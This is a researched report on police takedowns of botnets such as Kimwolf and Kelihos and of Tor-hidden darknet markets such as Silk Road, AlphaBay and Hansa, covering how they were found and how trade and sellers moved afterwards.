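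The network company Lumen blocked traffic to nearly 1,000 servers that controlled the botnets Aisuru and, later, Kimwolf. The security company XLab reported in December 2025 that after defenders repeatedly took down Kimwolf's control domains, its operators began to publish server addresses through the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of names stored on the Ethereum blockchain. In February 2026 they also turned to I2P, an anonymity network in which volunteers' computers relay encrypted traffic to hide the locations of sender and receiver. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that the operators said they had tried to add 700,000 bots to I2P. I2P's founder estimated that the network normally had only 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day, so if the operators' figure is right, the bots outnumbered the usual devices by at least 35 to 1.

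Many of the new devices didn't relay traffic properly, and existing users could no longer connect reliably. About a week later I2P was still at half its normal capacity. The operators said they had disrupted I2P by accident, which is plausible because they needed it to work. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracked the botnet, thought they were testing I2P and Tor as backups. There is little evidence that they ever moved most of the botnet's control traffic there.

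Kimwolf's bots tried to join the I2P network, which was too small to handle them. A blockchain dead drop puts much less strain on the service it uses, because each bot only has to read a short message occasionally.

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers used by four botnets, Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had infected more than three million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands, about 200,000 of them from Aisuru.

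It made sense to act against all four botnets together because they competed for many of the same vulnerable devices, so disrupting only one could have let the others take over its bots. JackSkid and Mossad had already copied Kimwolf's way of reaching devices behind home routers. Lumen found that JackSkid averaged more than 150,000 victims a day in early March, and Mossad more than 100,000. Seizing the servers didn't repair the devices, so another group could still infect them. The department issued its statement on the day of the operation, too early to report whether attack traffic fell.

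Canadian police searched the home of a 23-year-old Ottawa man on the same day and arrested him in May at the request of the United States. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster 'Dort' Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he faces charges in both countries. He had earlier told Krebs that somebody was impersonating him. Prosecutors say they connected him to Kimwolf through IP addresses, online accounts, payment records and messages, none of which the botnet's backup channels would have hidden.

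## Finding and seizing markets hidden by Tor

Like Kimwolf's alleged operator, the people who run darknet markets leave traces that their technology doesn't hide. Police have often found a market's server through its administrator, or the administrator through the server.

### How a site answers without revealing its address

Tor consists of several thousand relays, computers that volunteers run to pass on other people's traffic. When someone opens an ordinary website through Tor, their Tor software picks three relays and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and learns only where to send the rest. Only the first relay can see the visitor's internet address, and only the last can see the destination. The website still has an ordinary address.

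Darknet markets use a part of Tor called onion services, which hides the website as well as its visitors. The server first builds an anonymous path to a relay and registers that relay as an "introduction point", according to *The introduction protocol*, a specification by the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops Tor. The server normally has several introduction points. It signs a list of them and stores the list in a directory spread over many relays, much as BitTorrent's users store the entries of the DHT.

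The site's address, which ends in .onion, contains its public key. A visitor's program uses the address to find the signed list, then checks the signature with the key. According to the Tor Project, this proves that the list came from that site. The program then picks another relay as a "rendezvous point" and sends it a one-time secret. It also sends the relay's identity and the secret to the server through an introduction point. The server builds its own path to the rendezvous point and presents the secret, and the relay joins the two paths. Messages now pass through about six relays, and neither side learns the other's internet address.

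Police can't redirect a .onion address as they did botnets' domain names, because .onion names have no registry that a court could order to do it. Whoever holds the site's private key controls the address, and the key is normally on the server. Police who seize the server can therefore post a notice at the same address or run the market themselves. An operator who still has a copy of the key can compete with them for the address by publishing a new list of introduction points, which is one reason to arrest the operator at the same time.

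### What a market can't spread out

Besides the listings and ratings, a market's server usually handles payments. A buyer pays in cryptocurrency, and the market holds the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery or a deadline passes. It then pays the seller, minus a commission. Staff settle disputes.

The market's wallet can therefore contain a lot of its users' money, which police can seize and administrators can steal. Users call it an exit scam when administrators close a market and keep the money. Some markets have offered a safer arrangement in which the buyer, the seller and the market each have a key, and any two of them can release the payment. But this takes more effort, and many users preferred ordinary escrow.

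Sellers can take part of their reputation with them if a market closes. Many sign their messages with PGP, an encryption program that also produces digital signatures. Fares, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes how the drug market Archetyp encouraged new sellers to use these signatures to prove who they had been on earlier markets. But the customer ratings were still in each market's database.

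A market's wallet keys can incriminate an administrator long after the server has gone. Dream Market's administrators closed it in 2019, before police had identified the most senior of them. According to *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace* (2026), an announcement by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, someone moved commission money out of the market's old wallets in late 2022, which only a holder of the original keys could have done. Prosecutors allege, but have not yet proved, that this was Owe Martin Andresen, and that he used some of the money to buy gold bars and had them sent to his home in Germany. German police arrested him in May 2026.

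### How police found the markets

Courts have tested very little of what the public knows about how police found the largest markets.

| Market | Closed | What led police to it | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | October 2013 | The administrator's old forum posts; a server that revealed its address | Trial evidence for the posts; disputed for the server |
| Silk Road 2.0 and other sites (Operation Onymous) | November 2014 | Possibly an attack on Tor itself | Court records confirm it for one staff member, not for the servers |
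| AlphaBay | July 2017 | The administrator's email address in automatic messages | US court filing; the defendant died before trial |
| Hydra | April 2022 | Information that its servers were in Germany | Police statements |
| Archetyp | June 2025 | Years of tracing money and analysing digital evidence | Police statements with few details |

Silk Road opened in early 2011 and was the first large market to combine Tor with Bitcoin. A tax investigator helped identify its administrator, Ross Ulbricht, by searching the web for the earliest mentions of the site. In January 2011 someone called "altoid" had recommended it on a forum about psychedelic mushrooms, as if he had come across it by chance. That October an account with the same name advertised a job on a Bitcoin forum and gave an email address containing Ulbricht's full name.

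The FBI separately found Silk Road's server in Iceland, and police there copied its contents in July 2013. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014) gives the official explanation of how the FBI found it. Tarbell, who had since left the FBI, wrote that he and a colleague typed entries into Silk Road's login page and examined the traffic that came back. One internet address in that traffic didn't belong to any known Tor relay, and when he entered it in an ordinary browser, part of the login page appeared.

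Ulbricht's lawyers and several security researchers found this hard to believe. The server's settings should have blocked visitors who didn't come through another Silk Road machine. Its logs also seemed to show the FBI reaching a database management page, not the login page. Some suspected that an intelligence agency had supplied the address, but no public evidence shows this.

The trial judge never resolved the dispute. She refused to exclude the evidence because Ulbricht hadn't claimed a privacy interest in the server, which would have meant connecting himself to it. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017) didn't resolve it either, because his appeal concerned other evidence, including orders that let investigators record which internet addresses his connection contacted. According to the National Law Review, the judges rejected his argument that this recording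 violated his constitutional rights.

The evidence that Ulbricht ran the site was much stronger. On 1 October 2013, FBI agents staged a quarrel behind him in a San Francisco library and took his laptop while he was logged in as Silk Road's administrator. If he had closed the laptop, encryption might have locked them out. It contained a diary, chat logs and a Bitcoin wallet. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*, the government seized $18 million worth of bitcoin from the wallet and traced most of it to the servers in Iceland.

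### Operation Onymous and the attack on Tor

In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States seized many hidden sites at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. The best-known target was Silk Road 2.0, which former staff of the first Silk Road had launched a month after it closed. Europol first announced the takedown of more than 410 hidden services, but later put the number of separate sites at 27. The police missed two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution.

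Many people thought the police must have found a weakness in Tor, because they had located so many servers at once. The most likely explanation is an attack earlier that year. From the end of January 2014, somebody ran more than a hundred relays that secretly worked together. When one of them answered a directory request about an onion site, it sent the reply in a pattern that encoded the site's name. If another of these relays was first on the path, it could read the pattern and see the internet address of the visitor or server connected to it. The attackers could then match the address to the site, which Tor is supposed to prevent.

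Tor's developers removed the relays on 4 July. In 2016 a US judge confirmed that a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, studying Tor with Defense Department funding, had identified the internet address of a Silk Road 2.0 staff member, and that the FBI had subpoenaed it. The institute may well have located some of the Onymous servers through the same research, but the authorities haven't confirmed this. Tor's developers have since changed the directory so that a relay's operator can't tell which site a list belongs to without already knowing the site's address.

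The drop from 410 services to 27 sites also shows why the number of onion addresses is a poor measure of a takedown, since one person can create as many as he likes for free. In Operation Alice in March 2026, police shut down more than 373,000 addresses, according to eucrim's *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform*. All belonged to one suspect, who used 105 servers to advertise child abuse material and criminal services that he never delivered.

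### From an old email to years of investigation

AlphaBay was the largest market of its time, with an estimated 200,000 customers and more than $1 billion in transactions since 2014. When it opened, its automatic welcome messages included the personal email address of its administrator, Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Thailand. According to a US forfeiture complaint, investigators learned of this in December 2016 and connected the address to his accounts elsewhere. He had also used his AlphaBay nickname, "Alpha02", on a technology forum in 2008.

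Thai police arrested Cazes in Bangkok on 5 July 2017, after driving a car into his gate to get him out of the house. His laptop was unlocked and logged in to AlphaBay, and it contained passwords for the servers. He died in his cell a week later, apparently by suicide, so the case never went to trial.

Hydra was much bigger still, with about 17 million customer accounts, mostly in Russia and neighbouring countries. In 2021 German police received information that its servers might be in Germany, and they spent months working out which company hosted them. They seized the servers in April 2022, along with bitcoin worth about €23 million. They didn't need Russia's cooperation or the administrators' names because the servers were in Germany. The police haven't said exactly how they found the servers.

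The authorities have published even less about Archetyp. Drink and Drugs News' *‘Longest standing’ dark web drug market shut down by police* reports that investigators spent years tracing money, analysing digital evidence and working out how the site was built. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders, says this kind of work identified the people behind the market and located its servers. In June 2025 police took the servers offline in the Netherlands and arrested the alleged administrator, a 30-year-old German, in Barcelona. Archetyp had more than 600,000 users and handled at least €250 million in sales over five years, according to Help Net Security's *Police shut down long-running dark web drug market*.

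Archetyp's sellers accepted only Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal who pays whom, according to Clubic's *354 arrestations dont 23 en France dans une opération mondiale*. Payments inside the market would therefore have been hard to trace. Investigators may have had more success tracing money when the operators paid for servers or exchanged their earnings for ordinary currency, but this is a guess.

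The market seizures police announced in the first half of 2026 were smaller. In March, London's police closed AEGIS Marketplace, which had 30 active sellers and an estimated turnover of almost £2 million a year. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes website making millions in drug sales* says officers infiltrated the site and retrieved server data that identified administrators, sellers and customers, but doesn't explain how they got in. In May, German and Spanish police shut down a new version of Crimenetwork, a German-language market. Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* puts its revenue at €3.6 million. The suspected operator allegedly set up new servers within days of the original market's closure in December 2024.

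Most of the known ways of finding a market didn't involve breaking Tor's encryption. BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026), a security analyst's review of British cases, lists several that any patient investigator could use. A badly configured server may reveal its real address or use a security certificate that also appears on an ordinary website. An administrator may have reused a nickname or password that turns up in stolen data from an old gaming forum. Undercover investigators can also spend months gaining the trust of a market's staff. An administrator has to avoid all these mistakes for years, including before the market was worth investigating.

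Investigators can still use a seized server after the market has closed because it contains the accounts and sales history. Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026) describes an international operation, from May 2025 to October 2026, against people who had traded on Archetyp and four other markets, all already offline.

### The covert takeover of Hansa

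Dutch police collected far more evidence from Hansa, one of the larger markets in 2017, by keeping it open. The security company Bitdefender had given them information about a Hansa server in the Netherlands. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) describes how the police got into that server and how this led to two administrators in Germany.

German police arrested both men on 20 June 2017. The two were also suspected of running a site for pirated e-books, so anyone who heard of the arrests had no reason to connect them with Hansa. Afilipoaie and Shortis write that the administrators then told police about another server in Germany and the main one in Lithuania. The Dutch officers later told *Wired* magazine that they had already found the Lithuanian server by following a Bitcoin payment to its hosting company. In both accounts, the police needed the administrators' cooperation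 to take over the site without interrupting it.

The police linked the Lithuanian server to one in the Netherlands and copied the database as it changed. They had the source code, so they could alter the site, and they had the site's keys, so visitors could keep using the same address. Officers studied the administrators' old chats and imitated them in messages to Hansa's moderators, who kept working without noticing the change.

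According to the officers, they made these changes to collect evidence:

- Hansa had stored passwords only in scrambled form. The police recorded them as users typed them, which let them try the same passwords on other markets.
- Hansa could encrypt a buyer's message so that only the seller could read it. The police saved a copy just before encryption, often with the buyer's postal address.
- The site normally removed hidden data, such as the location where a seller took a photograph, from pictures of the goods. The police kept this data. They then deleted the existing pictures, blamed a technical fault and asked sellers to upload them again. This revealed the locations of more than 50 sellers.
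- Sellers could download a file to help them recover their money if Hansa closed. The police replaced it with a spreadsheet that contacted a police server when someone opened it, revealing that person's internet address. It worked on 64 sellers.

The police also changed how escrow payments requiring two of three keys worked, so that they could seize the money when they closed the site. This safer form of escrow still depended on users trusting the market's software.

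The FBI, meanwhile, was preparing to close AlphaBay. According to *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018), the two forces timed their actions so that AlphaBay's users would move to Hansa while the Dutch police were running it. AlphaBay went offline on 5 July, and the authorities said nothing. Many users assumed that the administrators had stolen the money. New registrations at Hansa rose eightfold, and the police had to close registration for a time. This didn't look suspicious, because other markets had done the same when a rival closed.

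On 20 July the FBI and Europol announced both operations and closed Hansa. Europol counted 27 days of police control. If the last day was 20 July, the count began on 24 June and may leave out the first days of the transfer. Hansa handled about 1,000 transactions a day during that time, and the police collected about 10,000 postal addresses and thousands of messages. They also wanted users to distrust other markets, since the police might now be running any of them.

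The police can be criticized for running a drug market. They oversaw roughly 27,000 transactions, at 1,000 a day. Most were probably for drugs, and some of the buyers may have come to harm. Dutch law normally requires police to seize dangerous goods if they know where the goods are, with exceptions only for weighty reasons. The police intercepted some parcels but couldn't stop most. They banned sales of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts. The ban reduced the worst risk, but it also meant that the police were deciding which illegal drugs people could sell.

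The police replied that the trade would have taken place anyway. This is plausible for most of it, because Hansa's customers were already buying drugs online and anyone who left AlphaBay could use Dream Market. But nobody knows how many purchases would have been delayed or abandoned if both markets had closed on 5 July, and the plan deliberately gave AlphaBay's customers somewhere else to buy. The defence is also weaker for the later part of the operation, when the police had already made most of the technical changes and were mainly collecting more names.

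A more practical worry is that officers who control a market's money and accounts may steal from it. Two US agents who investigated the first Silk Road went to prison for stealing bitcoin during the case. One of them used an arrested employee's account to reset sellers' passwords and empty their wallets. Dutch police had much wider access at Hansa. Nobody has publicly accused them of anything similar, but outsiders could not check what they were doing until the operation was over.

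## Where buyers and sellers went after market seizures

After most seizures, total darknet sales have dropped for weeks or months and then recovered as people moved to other markets. Researchers can track this through buyers' reviews. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) repeatedly copied the pages of 35 markets and estimated sales on the 16 most important. They counted each review as one sale at the item's price at about that time. They discarded some implausibly high prices, because sellers who run out of stock often keep a listing and its reviews but raise the price, sometimes to millions of dollars, to prevent orders.

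The method seems to work, since its estimate is close to what the administrator of Silk Road 2.0 told an undercover agent in September 2014, that the market was selling $6 million to $8 million of goods a month. Counting listings is easier but less reliable, because sales per listing can change quickly. On Evolution, another large market, average daily sales per listing fell from $85 to $19 in about two months as new sellers arrived.

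### How quickly sales recovered

Silk Road was selling about $300,000 of goods a day in mid-2013. After police closed it that October, many of its users went to two smaller rivals, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) reports that Sheep's drug listings rose from 4,358 to 8,457 in the second half of October. Soska and Christin estimate that by late January 2014, when Silk Road 2.0 was also open, total sales were far above their level before the seizure, and that they later reached $650,000 a day.

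Bhaskar and his co-authors analysed more than 1.5 million drug sales and found no evidence that the closures of Silk Road, Silk Road 2.0 or Evolution had deterred buyers or sellers. They suggest that press coverage of the first closure may even have attracted new customers. But online drug sales were growing fast in those years, so sales that returned to their old level after a seizure might have been higher without it.

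Operation Onymous, the international action of November 2014, had a clearer effect. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) used weekly copies of five markets from January 2014 to March 2015. Police had seized three of them: Silk Road 2.0, Cloud 9 and Hydra, a small market unrelated to the later Russian one of that name. The number of reviews fell for about nine weeks, including on the two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution, then rose well past its old level. Prices hardly changed, although economists would normally expect sellers to charge more when their risk rises.

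The sharpest recorded drop in darknet market income followed the seizure of the Russian market Hydra in April 2022. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the average daily income of all darknet markets fell from $4.2 million just before the seizure to $447,000 just after. Hydra had handled most of the world's darknet trade, and its customers had no established alternative of a similar size. Several new Russian-language markets competed to replace it over the following months.

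Chainalysis's 2025 report on cryptocurrency crime estimated that darknet markets took in just over $2 billion in bitcoin in 2024, or about $5.5 million a day. The company revises its estimates as it identifies more accounts, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the ones from 2022, but the trade had evidently recovered most of what it lost. The total leaves out Monero payments, and therefore everything buyers spent on Archetyp.

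### The sellers who didn't come back

Total sales can recover even if many of the original sellers have gone. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni checked whether dealers active in the five weeks before Operation Onymous were selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

| Where the dealer had been selling | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on seized markets | 6% | 7% | 8% |
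| Only on surviving markets | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

The researchers counted more than nine in ten of the dealers who had relied on the seized markets as gone, but the operation probably drove out a smaller share. They matched dealers by name, so anyone who came back under a new name counted as gone, as did anyone who moved to a smaller market or sold on the street. Some dealers would have stopped anyway, since half of all sellers in Soska and Christin's data were active for 220 days or less.

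Most of these losses would have made little difference to total sales. About 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth, while the top 1% accounted for just over half of all sales. A seizure can therefore remove hundreds of small sellers without much effect on trade, as long as the large ones have a shop elsewhere. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also found that buyers concentrated their purchases on fewer sellers after the operation, presumably ones they already trusted.

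### An ordinary closure and a covert one

Police closed AlphaBay on 5 July 2017, and on 20 July the Dutch police announced that they had been running Hansa. This let researchers compare two kinds of police action.

Total trade recovered as it had before. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) reports weekly sales estimates that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute made from buyers' reviews between May and July. Total sales fell when AlphaBay closed, but Hansa's more than doubled the following week, and within a month of the closure the total was back to its earlier level. However, the series ends less than two weeks after the police revealed what they had done at Hansa, and buyers often post reviews days or weeks after a sale, so the estimates would have missed a slower loss of confidence.

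Many of the displaced users went to Dream Market. Van Wegberg and Verburgh found that registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60, and reached 180 on some days. They then searched for all 220 vendors who joined Dream Market in July and August on Grams, a search engine that linked sellers' accounts across markets by username and PGP key. Half had sold on AlphaBay, 2% on Hansa and 8% on both, while the other 40% had no history on Grams. The paper also gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but that doesn't fit its count of 131 migrating vendors.

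Two thirds of the 131 migrants had kept both their username and their key. After 20 July, the number of vendors from AlphaBay levelled off while the number without a history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of the apparent newcomers were established sellers who had given up their names and reputations because the police might have identified them. The two researchers identified a few who had tried this but registered their new key with an old email address.

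That interpretation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Some vendors without a history must have been real beginners, and the study doesn't show how many beginners joined in an ordinary month. The flow from AlphaBay would probably have slowed by late July anyway, since most people who wanted to move had already had two weeks to do it. Few vendors came from Hansa partly because it was a much smaller market.

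Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, assessed buyers' trust by comparing the revenue of vendors with perfect ratings to that of vendors with slightly lower ones. The gap should widen when buyers are nervous, because they will prefer the safest choice. After the police revealed the Hansa operation, the gap between five-star and four-star vendors on Dream Market widened by 32.5 percentage points. If five-star vendors had earned 20% more before, for example, they would have earned 52.5% more afterwards. Chua found no significant change after AlphaBay's closure.

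Chua's finding is the best evidence that a covert operation damages trust in a way that an ordinary seizure doesn't. But AlphaBay's closure didn't look like an ordinary seizure to its users, many of whom at first took it for an exit scam. Bradley and Stringhini, in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, studied discussions on two Reddit forums for darknet users, where news of the alleged administrator's arrest arrived on 13 July. A week later the police announced both operations together. Part of what Chua measured may therefore be the shock of learning that police had closed AlphaBay too. Dream Market also went offline several times that month, which could have made its buyers more cautious regardless of the police operations.

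In forum posts from the first week after AlphaBay disappeared, users mostly recommended Hansa as the replacement. Once they learned of the covert police operation at Hansa, they worried that the next recommended market would also be a trap, and they struggled to agree on one. Of the comments that stated a plan, about 85% were still from people who meant to continue, down from about 93% before the police involvement came out. Some of these people now planned to buy only small amounts or deal directly with sellers they knew. Both percentages may be too high, since people who quit had little reason to keep posting.

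Bradley and Stringhini compared this with Operation Hyperion, in which police in several countries wrote to, phoned or visited suspected buyers and sellers in late 2016. Swedish police alone claimed to have spoken to 3,000 suspects. Forum users hardly discussed the operation, and many took the warnings as a sign that the police couldn't make arrests.

All these studies of covert policing concern the same operation, so they can't show how another one would turn out. The Dutch police had an unusual opportunity because they controlled the obvious alternative when the largest market closed. Users might react more strongly to a second operation because it would confirm their fears, or less strongly because they had learned to encrypt their own messages. None of the measurements continued long enough to show when the distrust wore off.

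### Administrators who steal the money

Darknet markets usually close without being seized by police. Soska and Christin record how 27 of the 35 markets they studied closed. Police seized seven, six closed voluntarily, and 14 ended in theft or suspected theft by their owners. This kind of theft, called an exit scam, becomes more tempting as the sum in escrow grows.

A seizure can increase the temptation for a rival market's administrators to steal users' money, because it sends them more customers. Sheep Marketplace disappeared with its users' money within two months of Silk Road's closure. After Operation Onymous, Evolution accounted for about 72% of the reviews in Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's data. In March 2015, its administrators vanished with bitcoin that press reports valued at about $12 million.

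Something similar seems to have happened after police closed Archetyp in June 2025. Many users moved to Abacus, which had its best month ever, according to TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency. Users soon complained that they couldn't withdraw their money. The administrator blamed the rush of new customers and an attack on the site, but daily deposits fell from about $230,000 to $13,000, and Abacus went offline in July. TRM Labs thought an exit scam was the most likely explanation, though it couldn't rule out an unannounced police operation.

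A theft can hurt only the market where it happens. When Silk Road 2.0 lost its users' bitcoin in February 2014, its sales fell until April, while its competitors' sales held up. Users blamed Silk Road 2.0's administrators and moved to other markets. The police at Hansa were trying to prevent such moves by making every market look equally dangerous.

### Keys, forums and second shops

A seller who moves to another market can use a PGP signature to convince old customers that the new account is genuine. Anyone who saved the seller's public key from the old market can check the signature, and the key still works after police seize that market. Between two thirds and three quarters of sellers on the original Silk Road had a usable key, as did close to 90% on Agora and Evolution by early 2015.

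The key also ties the seller to everything he did under the old name. That link became dangerous with the seizure of Hansa, and about a quarter of the identifiable sellers who moved to Dream Market had replaced their keys.

Established sellers often have a second shop before the first one closes. Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues followed 979 seller names across 17 stolen-data markets around the seizure of DarkMarket in January 2021 (*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*). They drew a link from one market to another whenever a seller on the first started listing goods on the second. They found 95 links in the month before the seizure and 122 in the month after. One seller told them he had "plenty of backup storefronts already active" and that his customers would know how to find him.

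Market owners encourage this, for instance by waiving the deposit for sellers with a good record elsewhere. Ouellet and colleagues also cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that markets widely adopted ways of verifying sellers' identities after a major police operation. Police action may therefore have made it easier for sellers to move. The increase in links doesn't prove this, because the researchers had no comparison group and their program failed to copy all of DarkMarket in the three weeks before it closed.

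Sellers also need a place to tell customers where they have gone. After Archetyp closed, they mainly used Dread, a discussion forum on Tor. According to Fares, sellers posted proof of their identities on forums within hours, and many then opened shops on Abacus or another market, TorZon. Swindlers set up a fake "Archetyp V2" within 48 hours, and others impersonated well-known sellers to cheat customers who didn't check signatures.

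Fares argues that police should concentrate on the forums, messaging services and identity checks that let people regroup, since closing one market at a time leaves these in place. Users of many markets depend on Dread, a central forum, so its loss would probably make the next migration slower and more confusing. But a forum is easier to replace than a market because it doesn't have to hold anyone's money, and sellers can reach customers without it if they have their contact details.

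### Selling through Telegram

Some sellers now use Telegram, a messaging service, instead of relying on darknet markets. A seller can post a price list in a channel and take orders in private messages, and buyers don't need Tor. There is often no escrow, so a buyer who pays first has to trust the seller. Researchers have no equivalent of the markets' public reviews, so they can't easily tell how much of the drug trade has moved.

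Telegram runs on its owner's servers, so sellers who moved there have exchanged a hidden hub for one with a known owner. The company can delete channels, and in September 2024 it announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who break its rules, in response to valid legal requests. It had previously said it would do this only for terrorism suspects.

Deleting a market's accounts doesn't necessarily stop its trade. In May 2025 Telegram removed thousands of accounts linked to Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace that served mainly money launderers and online fraudsters. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had linked it to at least $27 billion in transactions. Many of its merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, a competing Telegram marketplace partly owned by Huione. Within weeks, Elliptic reported that Tudou's business was approaching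 Huione's former level. Telegram could have removed Tudou as well, but it would have had to keep looking for successors.

### OpenBazaar

After losing AlphaBay and Hansa, some Reddit users in Bradley and Stringhini's study wanted markets with no central server for police to seize. OpenBazaar already offered this. Programmers built the prototype at a Toronto hackathon in 2014, a few months after Silk Road closed. The company OB1 developed it with several million dollars of venture capital and released it in April 2016 as a way to trade lawful goods without commission.

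Each seller ran a program that hosted their shop on their own computer. Buyers' programs found shops through a distributed hash table, which BitTorrent users' programs also use to find each other. In a later version, other users' computers could store copies of a shop, so that it stayed visible when the seller was offline.

OpenBazaar used the same two-of-three-key escrow that some darknet markets offered, but the buyer and seller chose who held the third key. They picked a moderator from the users who offered this service. The moderator settled disputes but couldn't take the money alone, and no administrator held everyone's deposits, so an exit scam like Evolution's was impossible. A dishonest moderator could still conspire with one side.

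Reputation was harder to decentralize. Buyers on OpenBazaar could rate their purchases, but sellers could create extra accounts, buy their own goods and leave themselves good reviews. On a centralized market, a seller who does this pays commission on each fake sale, and staff may notice. OpenBazaar charged no commission and had no staff to police ratings, so a fake sale cost little more than the bitcoin transaction fees. The same ease of creating false identities lets defenders infiltrate peer-to-peer botnets.

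Very few people used OpenBazaar. James Arps and Nicolas Christin mapped the network every day for about 14 months in 2018 and 2019 for *Open Market or Ghost Town?* (2020). They saw 6,651 participants, more than half of them for no longer than a day. On average, about 80 were online at once. Most of the 24,379 items on offer appeared to be legal, but most of the sales they could measure appeared to involve illegal goods.

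OB1 withdrew its support in January 2021 because it ran out of money, not because of police action. The company had been paying for the servers that most users relied on to search and to connect their wallets. The program was open source, so others could have set up replacements, but there were too few users to make this worthwhile. As with LimeWire, most people depended on a central company, though the design didn't require one.

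OpenBazaar's failure doesn't prove that a drug market needs a hub. OB1 didn't build it for drug dealers, and the first version exposed users' internet addresses. Even after the developers added support for Tor, Arps and Christin observed only 980 participants using it. A version with better privacy might have attracted more people leaving seized markets, but moving to another central market was easier. A seller with a signing key could open a shop there within hours and find customers. On OpenBazaar, he would have been safer from seizure and exit scams but would have had almost nobody to sell to.

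## Arresting operators and developers

OpenBazaar failed when the company behind it could no longer pay to keep it going. Police can try to stop a network similarly by arresting its maintainers. An operator in custody can't send new orders, rent another server or fix the flaw that defenders used. Police may also get the operator's keys and passwords, as they did when they seized Ross Ulbricht's laptop while it was unlocked. But an arrest doesn't clean infected machines or withdraw code that other people have copied, and customers can buy elsewhere.

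### Kelihos before and after the arrest

The spam botnet Kelihos is the best test of what an arrest adds to a takedown, because defenders took over several versions of it while its operator, Peter Levashov, was free. Levashov, a Russian, also admitted running two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac, according to CyberScoop's *Pioneering spammer Peter Levashov is sentenced to time served after 33 months*. Kelihos appeared in late 2010, shortly after a takedown of Waledac.

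In September 2011, Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over a version of the Kelihos botnet with about 40,000 infected machines. Six months later, a new version had more than 118,000. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes how four organizations took it over by corrupting its peer lists. CrowdStrike took over another version in February 2013, on stage at a security conference. By that summer, Levashov was running a fifth version, which CrowdStrike estimated at 50,000 to 75,000 machines.

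Levashov could rebuild because he lost only the infected machines in the takeovers. He still had his program, and he could pay other criminals to install it on new computers. He also had customers, whom he charged $200 per million ordinary advertising emails and $500 per million emails designed to steal passwords, according to Nextgov's *Feds make arrest in decade-long botnet probe* (2017).

The botnet needed constant work. Antivirus companies learn to recognize a malicious program once they have a copy, so its makers keep changing how they encrypt it. According to court records quoted in *Kelihos botmaster Peter Levashov to be sentenced today* (Dissent, 2021), a supplier helped Levashov build a system that changed the encryption several times a day. When Stone-Gross's team checked two samples in March 2012, only 13 of 42 antivirus programs detected one and 15 detected the other.

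Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona on 7 April 2017. The FBI had connected him to Kelihos through email registrations, phone information and records from services such as iCloud and Foursquare. The day after the arrest, the FBI started blocking the botnet's domains. *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet* describes court orders that also let the authorities redirect the bots to substitute servers and block any commands from Levashov's side. CrowdStrike again corrupted the peer lists and counted 50,541 infections at the sinkhole.

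No sixth generation is publicly known. Because the arrest and the takeover happened together in 2017, we can't tell from that operation alone which mattered more. But Levashov had come back after each earlier takeover, which used similar methods without an arrest. The arrest is the most likely reason he didn't come back again, although the court orders may have helped.

The length of Levashov's sentence can't have been the reason, because in July 2021 the judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served. Prosecutors had asked for 12 to 14.5 years. According to The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*, the judge thought Levashov was no longer in a position to offend again.

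Most operators in Russia are safe from US prosecutors as long as they stay there, because Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running GameOver Zeus and later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but he is still free. His botnet never regained its former size, so a thorough takeover can last without an arrest. But Bogachev may also have had less reason to rebuild than Levashov, since he had probably already made a fortune.

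### Mirai's published code

Mirai spread in 2016 by trying a short list of factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and other household devices. In September its operators used it against Brian Krebs's news site, in what was then the largest denial-of-service attack on record. On 30 September one of its developers published the source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) says he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked the internet company Dyn and cut off many people's access to Twitter, Netflix and other services.

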